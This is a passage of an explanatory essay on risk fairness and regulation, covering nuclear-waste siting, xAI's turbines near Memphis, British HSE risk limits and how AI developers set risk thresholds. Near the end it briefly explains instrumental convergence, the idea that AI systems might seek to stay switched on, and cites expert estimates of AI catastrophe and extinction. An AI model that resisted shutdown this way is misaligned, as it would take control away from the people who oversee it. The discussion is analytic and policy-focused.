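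In February 1994 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to identify and address disproportionate harm to the health and environment of minority and low-income populations. The order gave nobody a right to sue, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The pollution and civil rights laws it relied on remain in force.

### Three demands

The environmental justice movement demands more than an equal distribution of pollution. In *Defining Environmental Justice* (2007), the political theorist David Schlosberg distinguishes between a fair distribution of the danger, a fair say in the decision, and recognition, which means that officials treat the people affected as equals and take their knowledge and way of life into account.

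A lack of recognition can distort a risk estimate. For years, American regulators set water standards on the assumption that people ate 6.5 grams of fish a day. A 1994 survey of four Native American tribes on the Columbia River found that adults ate about 59 grams a day, so a limit that was safe for someone eating 6.5 grams let them take in about nine times as much of any poison in the fish.

A risk can be tiny on average and still meet none of the three demands. Suppose a plant supplies a state of ten million people and gives each of its 1,000 neighbours a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. The expected toll is one death every ten years, and the average risk across the state is 1 in 100 million, but the neighbours' risk is 10,000 times the average. If officials chose the site because the neighbours seldom vote, told them after construction began and never asked about their health, the low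 average does not resolve any of their complaints. Similarly, face-recognition software is very accurate overall, but most of the Americans known to have been wrongly arrested because of it are Black.

### Paying people to accept a hazard

Companies and governments often try to make an unequal risk fair by paying the people who bear it. The best-known test of how people react comes from Switzerland, which in 1993 was considering the village of Wolfenschiessen as a site for a nuclear waste repository. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, reports that 50.8% of the 305 residents interviewed said they would accept it. When interviewers asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, which ranged from $2,175 to $6,525, support fell to 24.6%. The interviewers then raised the offer for those who had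 refused, and only one person accepted. In a second survey of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4% when money was offered, as the Solving for Pattern blog post *Crowding-out* (2013) also notes.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that payment crowds out civic duty. People who would accept the waste because it has to go somewhere do not want to be bribed. People might also take a large offer as a sign that the site is more dangerous than they had thought, although few respondents said so. One weakness of the design is that everyone answered the unpaid question first, so some may have taken the second question as an invitation to reconsider.

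The village's later decision makes the result harder to generalise. In 1994 it signed an agreement worth 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for forty years, which its voters approved, according to Année Politique Suisse, a yearbook of Swiss politics. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63% voted in favour of hosting the operating company. The village had about 2,000 people, so the payment came to roughly 1,750 francs each a year, less than the smallest sum in the survey. But the money would go to the village, which had negotiated for it, and money for shared needs may feel less like a bribe than a personal payment does. The study therefore shows that private payments can backfire, but it doesn't show that all compensation does.

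The canton controlled the mining rights, so the village's agreement was not enough. The canton's voters rejected the project by 52.5% in 1995. In 2002 they rejected a smaller version, a test gallery, by 57.5%, while the village again voted in favour, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The nuclear industry then complained that a canton with 28,000 voters (Swissinfo's figure) could decide what happened to the whole country's waste. Parliament later abolished the cantonal veto.

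Each of these electorates had some claim to decide. The villagers would live closest to the waste, but they would also get most of the money, and a leak might spread beyond the village. Voters elsewhere in the canton would share some of the risk but get little of the money. The rest of Switzerland had used the electricity and needed to put the waste somewhere. A vote can therefore have opposite results depending on who can take part, so choosing the electorate settles much of the decision.

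The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette doubts that a local vote on nuclear waste can amount to informed consent. Geologists cannot say with confidence how a repository will behave over thousands of years, and people not yet born cannot agree to it, as Taebi also noted. Her argument seems right about consent in the strict sense, but it is a weaker objection to voting, because leaving the waste in temporary storage also imposes a risk on later generations.

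### When the community is poor

In 1997, leaders of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute, a tribe of about 120 people in the Utah desert, agreed to let power companies store up to 40,000 tons of used nuclear fuel on their reservation. The tribe had few other ways to earn money, partly because a chemical weapons testing ground and commercial waste sites already surrounded it. Some members opposed the lease and disputed the leaders' right to sign it. Utah also fought the plan, and the federal government blocked the lease in 2006.

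The companies did not threaten the tribe, and the government's protection did its members little obvious good. They lost the income and still lived beside the other hazards, which Utah and the federal government had allowed.

Still, their agreement would have been poor evidence that the arrangement was fair. Agreement is better evidence when people can refuse without giving up something they are already owed. If a town has to take a landfill to get the clinic that other towns get from ordinary taxes, a yes vote does little to show that the deal is fair. If the town already has its clinic and wants the landfill fees for a swimming pool, its decision deserves much more respect. Skull Valley was closer to the town without a clinic. A government that forbids such a deal on grounds of justice should also provide what the deal would have paid for, because a ban alone leaves the town without it.

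International standards give Indigenous peoples a stronger position than they give other communities. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), states should ensure that nobody stores hazardous materials on Indigenous land without the people's free, prior and informed consent. This means that the people agree without pressure, before the project begins, and knowing the facts. For most other projects, states need only consult "in order to obtain" consent, and many governments take this to mean that they may proceed without it. The declaration is not legally binding.

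This consent is collective. It avoids one weakness of the panels that engineers might ask to consent for others, because an Indigenous people usually has its own institutions with authority to decide. However, the dispute over the Skull Valley lease shows that members may disagree about who holds that authority. An ordinary neighbourhood has no such institution and can refuse only through a city, county or state that also answers to many other people.

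### The turbines near Memphis

In June 2024 the chamber of commerce in Memphis, Tennessee, announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build the "world's largest supercomputer" there to train its chatbot, Grok. Officials had negotiated with the company in private for months and gave few details about its power supply, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by lawyers for the project's opponents. The nearby neighbourhoods of South Memphis are mostly Black and already had cancer risks four times the national average, according to a press release from the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025).

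Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It did the same for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, but put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Residents mostly found out about the turbines by seeing or hearing them.

| Date | What happened | How residents found out |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Turbines arrived at the first data centre | They saw them, and a records request in August turned up no permits |
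| April 2025 | The mayor said that 15 of 35 turbines were running | Opponents' thermal photographs from the air showed more than 30 running |
| July 2025 | The county permitted 15 turbines | A public hearing in April, after months of operation |
| August to December 2025 | xAI installed 27 turbines in Southaven without a permit | Neighbours complained of noise in November, the first public sign |
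| March 2026 | Mississippi permitted a power plant with 41 turbines | A public hearing three weeks earlier |

The residents did get hearings. Hundreds attended the one in Memphis, where every speaker opposed the permit, and the county health department received more than 1,000 comments, according to *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (Hardiman, 2025). The department still issued the permit. That alone was not unfair, since a regulator has to apply the law whatever most commenters want, and people who support a project seldom attend hearings. The timing is harder to defend, because xAI had already run as many as 35 turbines for months without pollution controls, according to *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines* (Wittenberg, 2025), and the hearing came too late to affect that exposure.

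xAI said that its emissions controls would make the permitted site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", WREG reported. It had removed the unpermitted turbines after the lawyers threatened to sue. In December 2025 a local board dismissed the opponents' appeal by six votes to one. The company's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud", and the health department said federal officials had advised it that they needed no permit (the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, covered the hearing). A month later the Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable turbines require one.

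### What the turbines emit, and where people die

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, sued over the Southaven turbines in April 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), the NAACP says the turbines could emit over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The fleet then grew, and Earthjustice, one of the legal groups representing the plaintiffs, put the potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons a year in a press release, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* that the turbines actually emit about 1,900 metric tons a year.

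The same study used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs. Levels within five kilometres of the turbines rose by about half between April and July 2026, the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in the country. About 116,000 people live in the resulting hotspot. Of these people, 76% are Black, 27% are below the poverty line, and two-thirds live in Tennessee, whose government had no part in authorising the turbines. The nearest official monitor for the gas is 25 kilometres away.

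Qiang and colleagues also estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, or 8.5 if they use a more recent study of how fine particles affect health. The deaths do not follow the hotspot. They come from particles that form as the exhaust drifts, and half occur more than about 150 kilometres away. Even if all the nearer deaths fell on people in the hotspot, each person's yearly risk would be

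2.2 ÷ 116,000 ≈ 1 in 53,000,

and the real figure must be lower. The estimate leaves out childhood asthma and other direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, which would fall mostly on the neighbours, as the noise does. But most of the people whom the turbines are expected to kill live elsewhere, and nobody will ever know who they were.

State borders affect how much protection people get. Nearly all the harm comes from turbines without catalytic filters, which remove most of the nitrogen oxides. Over thirty years, fitting new turbines with filters would prevent damage worth about one and a half times what the filters cost. But only 18% of the deaths occur in Mississippi. A regulator that counted only those deaths, or only the harm during the one year a temporary turbine may stay, would find that the filters cost more than they saved.

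Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year. On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown held that this view did not bind the court and that the plant was not a "mobile source" under federal rules, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). Her ruling lets the NAACP's lawsuit continue. Eleven days earlier, the court had refused to let the Justice Department end the case. The department had argued that the NAACP could not sue over the government's objection, as Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reported. If the department had won, the neighbours would have lost one of their few remaining ways to challenge the exposure. Southaven residents have also filed a proposed class action over noise and home values.

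Supporters of the project point to investment, jobs and taxes. Mississippi's governor has said that xAI will invest more than $20 billion in Southaven, and the company has promised Memphis a plant that recycles waste water for cooling. The clearest benefit to the neighbours is a Memphis ordinance of August 2025, which sets aside 25% of the city's tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to its sites. That money could pay for a lot, but the ordinance came more than a year after the first turbines, so nobody agreed to the pollution in return for it. It also gives nothing to people in Southaven or farther downwind.

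Harm is therefore spread more evenly than the campaign against the turbines suggests, at least for deaths. The case on the other two demands is stronger, because residents had to discover basic facts for themselves and xAI ran the turbines before the public could comment on them.

### Towns that said no

Elsewhere, city councils have voted on data centres before construction. In August 2025 the council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and power it would use and to the secrecy around it. In December 2025 the council of Chandler, where residents had once attacked self-driving cars, rejected a data centre by seven votes to none.

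Refusals like these give residents a real say, but they may shift the risk rather than remove it. Project Blue's developer kept pursuing its plans outside Tucson's city limits, and xAI's affiliate bought the Southaven site on the same day that opponents appealed against the Memphis permit. If well-organised towns keep refusing, data centres may end up where people are less able to refuse, as hazardous waste did. A regional plan could prevent this, but it would mean overruling some of the towns.

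### Who is exposed and who could reduce the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is most exposed to AI risks and who is responsible for reducing them. These are the experts whose forecasts of catastrophe UQ News reported. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, out of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was within five years.

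The experts judged AI users and the wider public to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but at most moderately responsible for addressing them. They gave the most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

The people who bear a risk are often not the ones who manage it, and this need not be unjust. Airline passengers would die in a crash, but nobody expects them to maintain the engines. Saeri and colleagues point out that binding standards and legal liability give those responsible for aviation safety strong reasons to be careful, and that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. A developer that slows down for safety also bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

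If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. They then assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the danger. Five risks stayed above 10%:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with practical mitigation |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
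| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 11% |

Mitigation greatly reduced some of these figures. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell from about 22%, and the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21%. The risk from competition between developers fell from 17% to 7%.

"Catastrophe" here can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. At $10 million a life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the death threshold. A 12% chance of environmental catastrophe may therefore be mostly a chance of large financial losses. The risks also overlap, so adding the percentages together would overstate the total risk.

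The experts may also be too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than forecasters with good records. The survey described practical mitigation so briefly that each expert may have imagined a different policy. The finding about who is exposed and who is responsible depends less on exact probabilities, and the experts agreed on it more closely.

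The panel was unrepresentative of the people it described as most vulnerable. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of it, and members needed professional experience or published research on AI risk to qualify. Users and bystanders elsewhere might have ranked the dangers differently, much as the Columbia River tribes could have told regulators how much fish they ate.

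## How do regulators limit risks that nobody chose, and how does AI compare?

People who live beside a chemical works never agreed to the risk that it will explode. British regulators limit the chance that the works will kill any one neighbour, without claiming that the neighbours consented. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, published the figures it uses in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001, and wrote in 2025 that it did not intend to change the document's principles.

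### The British limits

The scheme began with nuclear power. After a public inquiry into a planned reactor, HSE produced a document in 1988 that compared nuclear risks with other industrial risks. The later version applies in principle to every hazard and divides risks of death into three regions.

| One person's yearly risk of death | HSE's usual response |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Rule the activity out, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
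| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerate the risk if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Treat it as broadly acceptable and seldom ask for more |

An operator in the middle region must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a robotaxi company could fit better night cameras for £3 million and expects them to save one pedestrian's life. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the company refuse. Under the British test it would probably have to buy the cameras, since three times the benefit is hardly a grossly disproportionate cost, but it could refuse if they cost £300 million.

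The scheme combines two ways of thinking that philosophers usually keep apart. Each person has a right not to be exposed to risk above the public limit, whatever the benefit to other people, while below that limit HSE weighs costs against benefits. The AI assistant with 100 million users can illustrate both, if its risks are treated as yearly. If 100 people with a rare implant were certain to die, their risk would be far above the public limit, and HSE would forbid the release however much everyone else gained. If a million users had a heart condition that raised their risk to 1 in 20,000, their risk would be below the limit, but the developer would still have to stop the assistant from answering questions about chest pain, because that would cost little.

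Nozick's complaint about thresholds applies here, because none of this explains why the public limit is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 20,000. HSE describes the figures as guidelines that reflect long experience of dealing with employers, workers and the public, and does not claim to have derived them from a theory.

The stricter limit is for the public, whom others put at risk "in the wider interest of society". This tenfold difference is an official allowance for unchosen risk, where Starr had suggested a factor of 1,000. Other official ratios are closer to HSE's than to Starr's. For the most frequent faults it considers, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets a target dose twenty times lower outside a British nuclear site than inside it. American radiation limits are fifty times lower for the public than for workers. Workers also have pay, training and monitoring that neighbours lack,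 so choice probably accounts for only part of these ratios.

Few people in Britain face risks close to the limits. In 1999/2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work. HSE writes that the limits "rarely bite", partly because it set them for the activities that are hardest to control. Most of the protection therefore comes from the duty to keep reducing the risk, which matters even where the average risk looks low. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, which is below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants in greater danger.

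American regulators may soon drop a similar duty for radiation. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, proposed to remove the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its rules and to raise some thresholds for public exposure (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026). The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the commission did so because people had come to read the duty as demanding every available reduction, however small, with no reasonable stopping point. Britain's test of gross disproportion is one way to set a stopping point. The NRC would replace the duty with a "graded approach", but an operator just under the limit might still have less reason to reduce exposure further.

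### Limits in other fields

Regulators elsewhere use different units, so their figures can look stricter or looser than they are. The launch limits below come from an American regulation, 14 CFR 450.101, published online as the eCFR's *Safety criteria*. The airliner figure comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), non-binding guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NRC's safety goals for reactors are a policy statement, and the pollution figure comes from a policy that the Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 1989 with its rules on benzene.

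| Hazard | Limit | Unit | Individual or collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | About 1 in 1 billion for each kind of failure that would kill two or more people | Per flight hour | Collective, though it ignores how many people are aboard |
| Reactors: accidents | 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents | Share of existing risk | Individual (an average person nearby) |
| Reactors: cancer | 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes | Share of existing risk | Collective (the population nearby) |
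| Space launches | 0.0001 expected deaths and serious injuries | Per launch | Collective |
| Space launches | A 1 in 1 million chance of death or serious injury | Per launch | Individual |
| Air pollutants | About a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer for the most exposed person | Over 70 years | Individual |

The pollution limit and Britain's limit for the public are both 1 in 10,000, but the British limit is for one year and the pollution limit is for 70, which comes to about 1 in 700,000 a year. The individual limit for launches is 1 in 1 million, a hundredth of the British figure, but it applies to each launch, however many there are. If someone lived near a site with 100 launches a year, each of which just met the limit, her yearly risk of death or serious injury would be about 1 in 10,000.

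Launch operators must meet both an individual and a collective limit, because a risk can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a rocket flew over a city of ten million people and exposed each of them to a 1 in 10 million risk. That is a tenth of the individual limit, but the operator should expect

10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1 casualty,

which is 10,000 times the collective limit. A popular chatbot could pass and fail in the same way.

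Airline safety, which most Australians in Noetel's survey wanted from AI, starts from a total. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the aim is for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could be fatal, the limit for each is

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per hour.

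By this reasoning, a manufacturer that doubled the number of potentially fatal failures would have to make each of them half as likely.

### What AI developers use instead

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) observes that neither the Act nor the other main frameworks for AI set a numerical limit for acceptable risk or give a technical method for checking whether a system meets one. Providers also largely certify their own systems. A company whose hiring program misreads one CV in fifty could therefore decide that this error rate is acceptable.

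It also matters when a company decides how much risk is acceptable, because a company that waits for the results of its risk analysis can choose a criterion that its product already meets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, in which an organisation sets its criteria while it is still planning, before it analyses the risks.

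The companies that build frontier AI mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's covers models that give attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks.

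Paying attention to capabilities is reasonable. British law places extra duties on sites that hold more than a certain tonnage of a dangerous chemical, and tonnage, like capability, measures what could go wrong rather than how likely it is. But an inspector can weigh chlorine, while AI companies often rely on private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. The chemical site must also keep its neighbours' risk of death within HSE's limits, however many safeguards it has installed. A capability threshold triggers safeguards but does not determine whether the remaining risk is low enough. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about autonomous robots, whose remaining risk may be more than society should accept even after designers have applied every available method of making them behave well.

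### Ten small additions

Developers may also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. OpenAI uses this concept to make its assessments depend partly on what other developers do. This is sensible up to a point, because if anyone can already download a model that generates instructions for breaking into a hospital's computers, a second model with the same ability adds little danger.

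The trouble is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose that without AI there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a cyberattack that kills many people, and that a rule lets each new model raise the existing risk by up to 20%. Ten developers release models one after another, and each uses its full allowance. The yearly risk is then

1.2^10 × 1/1,000 ≈ 6.2/1,000, or about 1 in 160.

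Every developer can truthfully say that it raised the risk by only a fifth, but together they have made the attack six times as likely. If the rule had instead allowed all AI models together to add 20% to the risk without AI, the yearly risk could not have gone above

1.2 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 830.

Developers can get a similar result without releasing their models one after another. If two are about to release equally dangerous models, each can argue that the other's release would create the danger anyway, and count its own marginal risk as zero.

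The NRC's safety goals are also relative to a baseline, but that baseline consists of other accidents and other causes of cancer, so the owner of a new reactor cannot make it look safer by pointing to the danger from old ones. A rule for AI could likewise leave AI out of the baseline and limit the total risk from all AI systems. Someone would then have to divide that total among the developers. An aircraft manufacturer can divide a risk allowance among the systems in its own design, but no one has the authority to do this for ten competing companies in several countries.

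### Fifty deaths

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act at least define the size of a catastrophe. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, both laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Neither definition includes a frequency above which such a risk is intolerable.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure goes back to Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed the danger, and ministers judged it just tolerable after some improvements. Engineers later turned that political decision into the 1 in 5,000 figure.

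HSE's standard counts only deaths, while the American definition includes serious injuries and financial damage, so the definition covers many events that would kill far fewer than 50 people. HSE also warns that its figure may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam. But the lack of a frequency in the American definition makes a practical difference. Suppose one developer thinks its model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to the deaths of more than 50 people, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. Both risks are catastrophic under the American definition, which gives no reason to treat them differently. Under HSE's standard, the first developer would have to stop or make its model safer, while the second could continue if it took all reasonably practicable precautions.

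A rough comparison suggests that AI may not meet the British standard. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 12% within five years, even with practical mitigation. That is about 1 in 40 a year. HSE's limit is for one site, so it would be unfair to hold the whole industry to it, but twenty developers that each just met the limit would together produce a risk of about

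20 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 250 a year.

The experts' figure is about six times higher, and they were considering disasters much larger than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Their estimates may well be too pessimistic, so the gap is a reason to investigate rather than proof that developers have exceeded the limit.

### Proposals for numbers

Levy and Perl propose to fill the gap in European law in two stages. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which a system may operate. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, without needing to know how it works inside. Because the authority would make the value judgment about acceptable risk, engineers could not adjust the standard to suit their results.

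When failures must be very rare, as with the AI assistant's one-in-a-million risk of death, testers who simply counted them would need millions of trials. Levy and Perl's method needs far fewer. It makes small random changes to an input, such as a picture of a road, and records how close each change brings the system to a wrong answer. It then extrapolates from the spread of those results to estimate how often the system would fail. On small neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI, the estimates came within 1% of the exact figures. But the method assumes that the results follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this is not always true. The method also covers only accidental errors, not deliberate attacks.

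A limit of this kind would suit the employer's hiring program. A regulator could decide that such a program may misread no more than one CV in 1,000, for any group of applicants large enough to test. The program that misreads one in fifty would then have an error rate 20 times the limit, and a good average would not excuse breaching the limit for applicants with foreign degrees. People can check whether a program has misread a CV, but it is much harder to list the ways a general-purpose model might contribute to a disaster.

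Anterola and colleagues address the harder case by estimating expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They then compare the harm with the model's help to the harm without AI. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs the victims $5 million. A new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%. The expected harm is

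without AI: 1,000 × 0.01 × $5 million = $50 million, and

with the model: 1,500 × 0.02 × $5 million = $150 million.

The model adds $100 million a year. It would add less if only trusted customers could use it, and probably more if anyone could download it. The comparison is with a world without AI, so ten developers could not each use the risk created by the previous one as a baseline.

Anterola and colleagues fill in this formula for cyberattacks but stress that many of the inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they would watch for an unusual increase in the speed of progress instead of estimating harm.

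Even with perfect data, expected harm would be an incomplete standard, because a low total can still include a large risk to a few people or a small chance of a disaster. HSE avoids both problems by limiting each person's risk and separately limiting the risk of accidents that kill many people at once.

### When the probabilities are poor

All these proposals need probabilities, but nobody has good ones for frontier AI. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by tracing how parts could fail, giving each failure a probability and combining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works when people can specify the failures in advance. They can't do that for a model that people use for almost anything and whose mistakes may look like correct answers. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art"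 methods of modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those are.

Errors can also multiply. Suppose an attack has five steps and an analyst estimates that a model has a 50% chance of completing each one. The estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds is then 0.5^5 ≈ 3%. If the true chance is 80% for each step, the attack succeeds 0.8^5 ≈ 33% of the time, and the analyst's estimate is too low by a factor of about ten. The harm is uncertain too. One estimate of the worldwide damage from cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

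A precise figure can make people feel safer than they are. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents, and its summary made that risk look minute. Reviewers found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The study's account of how accidents happen proved more useful than its risk totals, because it had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, which led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

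However, a regulator that refuses to name a number still sets a level of risk. If it lets a company release a model, it has allowed whatever risk the model carries, and its silence makes that level harder for anyone to dispute. Outsiders can sometimes work out what a decision implies. Suppose a developer declines to spend $100 million on a safeguard against a disaster that would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, the deaths would amount to a loss of $10 trillion, so the developer has acted as if the safeguard would lower the probability of the disaster by less than

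$100 million ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 100,000.

If the developer had to state that figure, other people could ask why it was so confident.

This reply does not improve the estimates, and a limit is useless if a company can meet it by choosing convenient assumptions. Regulators in other fields have the same problem to a lesser degree, and they do not rely on calculation alone. HSE demands stricter precautions as uncertainty grows. The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as showing that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, and it expects manufacturers to design aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic. Launch operators can meet one of their duties by limiting the harm that any reasonably foreseeable failure would do, without showing that the failure is unlikely.

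AI regulators could do the same. If estimates of a model's yearly risk ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and the limit was 1 in 5,000, they could treat the model as over the limit until its developer produced better evidence. They could also require that no single failure, such as a stolen password, be enough to cause a disaster. These rules would sometimes delay a safe model and hurt the people it would have helped, as Britain's delay in fortifying flour hurt families. But the developer can reduce the uncertainty by running more tests, which the people exposed to the model cannot do.

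## Can anyone authorise a risk to all of humanity?

If a British chemical works endangers its neighbours too much, a regulator can close it, and the neighbours can vote out a government that keeps it open. Frontier AI might kill people in every country, and no single regulator or electorate covers all of them. Besides objecting to the size of the risk, critics therefore argue that the companies building these systems have no permission to impose it.

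### The charge against the developers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signatories included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have now signed. Because the statement requires both conditions, the ban would stay in place until the public accepted superintelligence, even if every scientist thought it was safe.

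The philosopher Émile Torres accuses AI companies of "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people" (Torres, 2026, *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made much the same complaint in 2016. He told the New Yorker that if he were not involved himself, he would ask why these people "get to decide what happens to me" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). He was describing a plan to let people around the world elect representatives to a governance board, but OpenAI has never held such an election.

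Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make current AI possible, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that it faced a threat "that none of its members would choose" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The next month, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked employees of frontier AI companies whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink. Some had already left. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that the companies are on track to impose "an unprecedented level of risk on society".

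Anthropic has acknowledged existential risks in a prospectus, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. A prospectus is written for investors, who can decline to buy the shares, but everyone else bears the risk whether or not they read it.

### How large the risk might be

The lack of permission would matter little if the risk were negligible, as it is when somebody makes toast. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, does not think it is. In September 2026 he gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. If the yearly risk p is constant and adds up to 10% over ten years, then

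(1 − p)^10 = 0.9, so p ≈ 1%.

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's own risk is also about 1 in 100 a year. That is roughly 100 times the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.

Other experts think Hubinger's figure is far too high or far too low. Yann LeCun puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99% (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two outlooks, one that saw AI as a tool people can always switch off and another that expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought people generally overstate them.

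The least worried experts tended to know the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that communicating such ideas better would help. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the survey cannot show that learning about these ideas would change sceptics' minds. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied.

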